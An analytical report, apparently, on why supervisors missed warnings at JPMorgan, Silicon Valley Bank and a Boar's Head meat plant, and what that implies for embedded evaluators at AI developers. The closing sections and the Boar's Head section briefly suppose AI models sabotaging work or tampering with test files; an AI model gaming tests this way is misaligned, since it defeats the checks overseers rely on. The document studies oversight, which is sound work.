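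One reason was that the financial crisis had left supervisors badly overstretched. JPMorgan looked healthier than its rivals, so the team supervising it found it hard to argue for more staff. In 2011 the New York Fed reorganised the team. Only two members stayed, neither of whom had worked on the investment office's governance or market risk, and the handover lasted about six weeks. Staff learned how significant the trades were from press reports in April 2012.

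Several New York Fed staff also didn't know what continuous monitoring was supposed to produce. One told the inspector general that the term could "sometimes mean 20 different things to 20 different people".

The OCC got further when it examined the office's investment portfolios in July 2010 and told the bank to correct a lack of risk management policies. But the Treasury OIG found in *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014) that examiners didn't follow up. They had access to bank reports that showed the risk rising, and they didn't ask the bank to explain unprecedented gains in 2011. One gain, of about $400 million, came from the bankruptcy of American Airlines. The bank would have missed it if the airline had defaulted three weeks later, so the gain was a sign of how much risk the traders were taking.

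The OCC had focused on a different portfolio in the same office, which had grown from $70 billion to $350 billion and held mostly safe investments. Choosing by size was reasonable, but it drew the examiners' attention away from the smaller portfolio that caused the loss. The New York Fed might have redirected them, but it never told the OCC why it had wanted to examine the office. Relations between the two agencies were so poor that, by several accounts, the OCC once turned away New York Fed examiners who tried to join one of its examinations there.

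The Treasury's inspector general thought a stronger and quicker response might have limited the losses. The Federal Reserve's inspector general said it couldn't predict whether the missing examinations would have exposed the weaknesses. That caution seems right, at least for the 2010 examination, because JPMorgan was shrinking the portfolio that year and examiners might have found little to worry them.

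The loss also never threatened the bank, which still earned $21.3 billion in 2012. The new team had spent much of its time testing whether JPMorgan had enough capital, and the test indicated that the bank could survive losses about four and a half times as large. So although supervisors missed the trades, they may have been right about the most important question, which was whether the bank had enough capital.

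### Silicon Valley Bank: examined but not corrected

Silicon Valley Bank in California served technology companies. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

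Federal Reserve supervisors had issued 54 findings about Silicon Valley Bank since 2019, and the bank had 31 open findings at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's own review (2023). Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* notes that this was about three times as many open findings as similar banks had.

Michael Barr, who led the review, blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to handle basic risks. He also wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". They did not fully understand how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they found weaknesses, they didn't do enough to get them fixed. *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a press summary of the official inquiries, reports that the Federal Reserve began an enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed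 some seven months later.

More findings would probably not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. Its managers already had dozens to address, and a long list can make it harder to see the two or three that could destroy the company. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess future risks as well as current financial indicators.

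### Boar's Head: violations recorded one at a time

American meat plants can't operate without government inspection. At the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, state inspectors did this work on behalf of the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture. In 2024, liverwurst from the plant caused an outbreak of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, that made 61 people ill in 19 states and killed 10 of them.

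Nearly two years before the listeria outbreak, inspectors at the Boar's Head plant found rusted equipment, dripping condensation and green mould, and warned of a possible "imminent threat" to food safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Boar’s Head plant posed an ‘imminent threat’ years before listeria outbreak* (2024). They later recorded 69 violations in a single year, according to ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules*.

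Each time, the plant had to restore sanitary conditions. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) concluded that the records showed a pattern of conditions that raised the risk of contamination, and that inspectors needed better training and tools to recognise such patterns. Inspectors had treated the signs of a failing system as separate problems with simple remedies.

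The inspectors never saw the bacteria. FSIS tested the plant's products once a month, its highest routine frequency, and didn't find the contamination, which so few samples were likely to miss. If 1 product in 100 was contaminated, 12 random samples a year had only an 11% chance of including a contaminated one, and reaching a 95% chance would have taken about 25 years. Twelve clean results can rule out, with 95% confidence, only contamination rates above about 22%.

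Even intensive testing found very little. In late July 2024, during the outbreak, FSIS took 81 samples at the plant, and only one was positive. It came from a pallet jack, a trolley for moving goods, which travelled between the raw and finished meat areas. All 20 product samples were negative. On 25 July, the day the sampling ended, Maryland's health department confirmed the bacteria in an unopened package from a shop. FSIS then stopped the liverwurst line and, four days later, the whole plant. Boar's Head recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat.

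FSIS had the power to stop production by suspending its inspections, but it did so only after people had died. Members of Congress criticised the department for not acting more strongly on the earlier violations, according to Fortune (2025).

In one of the changes that followed, FSIS laboratories began testing for the whole *Listeria* group instead of only the species that makes people ill. Harmless relatives grow in the same conditions, so finding them shows that cleaning has failed. Looking for a more common warning sign makes a small sample more useful. An AI evaluator worried about rare, serious sabotage could likewise sample for frequent, minor sabotage, such as edits to test files, although a model that never does the minor things might still do the serious one.

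### Where each case broke down

| | Davis-Besse | JPMorgan | Silicon Valley Bank | Boar's Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors had a warning sign | By 2000 | By 2008 | By 2022 at the latest | By 2022 |
| They examined it | No | New York Fed, no; OCC, partly | Yes | Each violation, but not the pattern |
| They demanded a correction | No | OCC did, but didn't follow up | Repeatedly, but enforcement was too slow | Of each violation only |
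| Who exposed the problem | Repair workers | Journalists | Depositors | Health officials |

In every case, inspectors had part of the warning well before the failure, but somebody else exposed the problem. At San Onofre, too, the NRC had the paperwork years before the tube leaked. Working on site mainly improves awareness, but these agencies had a greater need for people to interpret what they had seen and to press the company until it fixed the problem.

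We can't use these failures to estimate how often inspection fails, because accidents that inspectors prevent don't lead to inquiries. Suppose 100 plants develop a dangerous fault and inspectors get 95 of them fixed. The public will read five reports, each describing warnings that inspectors missed. If inspectors got only 50 fixed, there would be 50 reports, and any one of them might read the same as one of the five.

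Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Jarratt's 69 violations come to little more than one a week, and we can't tell whether that is unusual without the figures for plants that made nobody ill. FSIS regulates about 2,600 establishments that make ready-to-eat meat and poultry. If 130 of them had records as bad as Jarratt's, a rule that closed them all would have prevented this outbreak but also shut 129 plants that caused none. Silicon Valley Bank's record is stronger evidence of a clear warning because we know that similar banks had far fewer open findings.

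The four studies avoid this problem by including places where nothing went wrong, but they mostly measure ordinary harm, such as injuries, pollution and risky loans. An inspection programme could reduce workplace injuries by 9% without changing the chance of a disaster. The study of savings and loans comes closest to measuring the effect on disasters, because it followed institutions until some of them collapsed.

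### What carries over to AI developers

The organisational failures are the most applicable to AI developers, because they have little to do with reactors or derivatives. A senior OCC examiner told the Federal Reserve OIG that it took about 18 months to become knowledgeable about JPMorgan, even after joining a team that already knew the bank. Apollo has four months at OpenAI and Transluce has six weeks. Their questions are narrower than a bank examiner's, but they will leave at about the point when they start to notice what is unusual about the company.

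OpenAI's four assessors could also repeat the mistake the two agencies made at JPMorgan, where the New York Fed believed the OCC was covering the risks. The assessors could guard against this by giving one another a list of the problems they noticed but didn't examine. OpenAI would have to permit this, since each assessor works under its own agreement.

AI evaluators will also share the problem of follow-up. After the JPMorgan losses, the OCC's internal reviewers said examiners should set a target date for each correction and check that the bank had met it. An embedded team could do the same and publish how many of its findings were still open and for how long. It could start with the vulnerabilities that OpenAI says it has patched but that METR and Redwood haven't rechecked.

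The comparison is weaker for measuring risk, because AI evaluators have no equivalent of the settled measures that nuclear and bank inspectors use. Those measures can mislead, and the Treasury OIG says examiners should have looked harder at a model that JPMorgan used in 2012 to estimate losses. But they give the inspector and the company something definite to argue about. An evaluator who finds an AI model tampering with tests can't say how much this raises the chance of a catastrophe, so she will often be like the inspector who saw rust at Davis-Besse and had no good way to tell whether it mattered.

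Inspectors embedded at AI developers also have much less power than the OCC or FSIS. The OCC fined JPMorgan $300 million, and FSIS could close a plant in a day. The embedded teams can only persuade the company and publish what their agreements allow. Legal power isn't enough, since the agencies in these cases had it and used it late, but without it, whether a problem gets corrected depends entirely on the company.

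Another reason not to apply the studies' figures to AI is that the workplaces and banks in them had to accept inspection and knew that the inspectors could punish them. A developer that invites evaluators may be more willing to listen, but it can end the arrangement if it dislikes what they say.

The cases also differ in speed. The corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over years, so the NRC had many chances to notice it. JPMorgan's portfolio tripled in one quarter, which is closer to the pace at an AI developer, and two teams of full-time supervisors with legal powers failed to keep up. Parts of the FAA fell behind even during the much slower certification of the 737 MAX.

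There are too few leading AI developers to repeat the Californian study, which needed 818 workplaces. Evaluators could instead run an experiment inside one company. They would choose at random which changes to review in full and which to leave unreviewed, then later count the serious faults in each group. They would review any change that plainly needed it and exclude it from the experiment.

Suppose 10% of unreviewed changes have a serious fault, and review cuts this to 5%. The evaluators would need about 430 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The imaginary six-person team, which reviews 20 changes a month, would take nearly two years to review that many. If review reduced faults by only 9%, the size of the effect on injuries in California, the rate would fall from 10% to 9.1%. Detecting that would take about 17,000 changes in each group, and the same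 team would need about 70 years.

A second team would have to do the counting without knowing which changes the first team had reviewed. Otherwise the reviewed changes might look worse only because somebody had examined them more closely.
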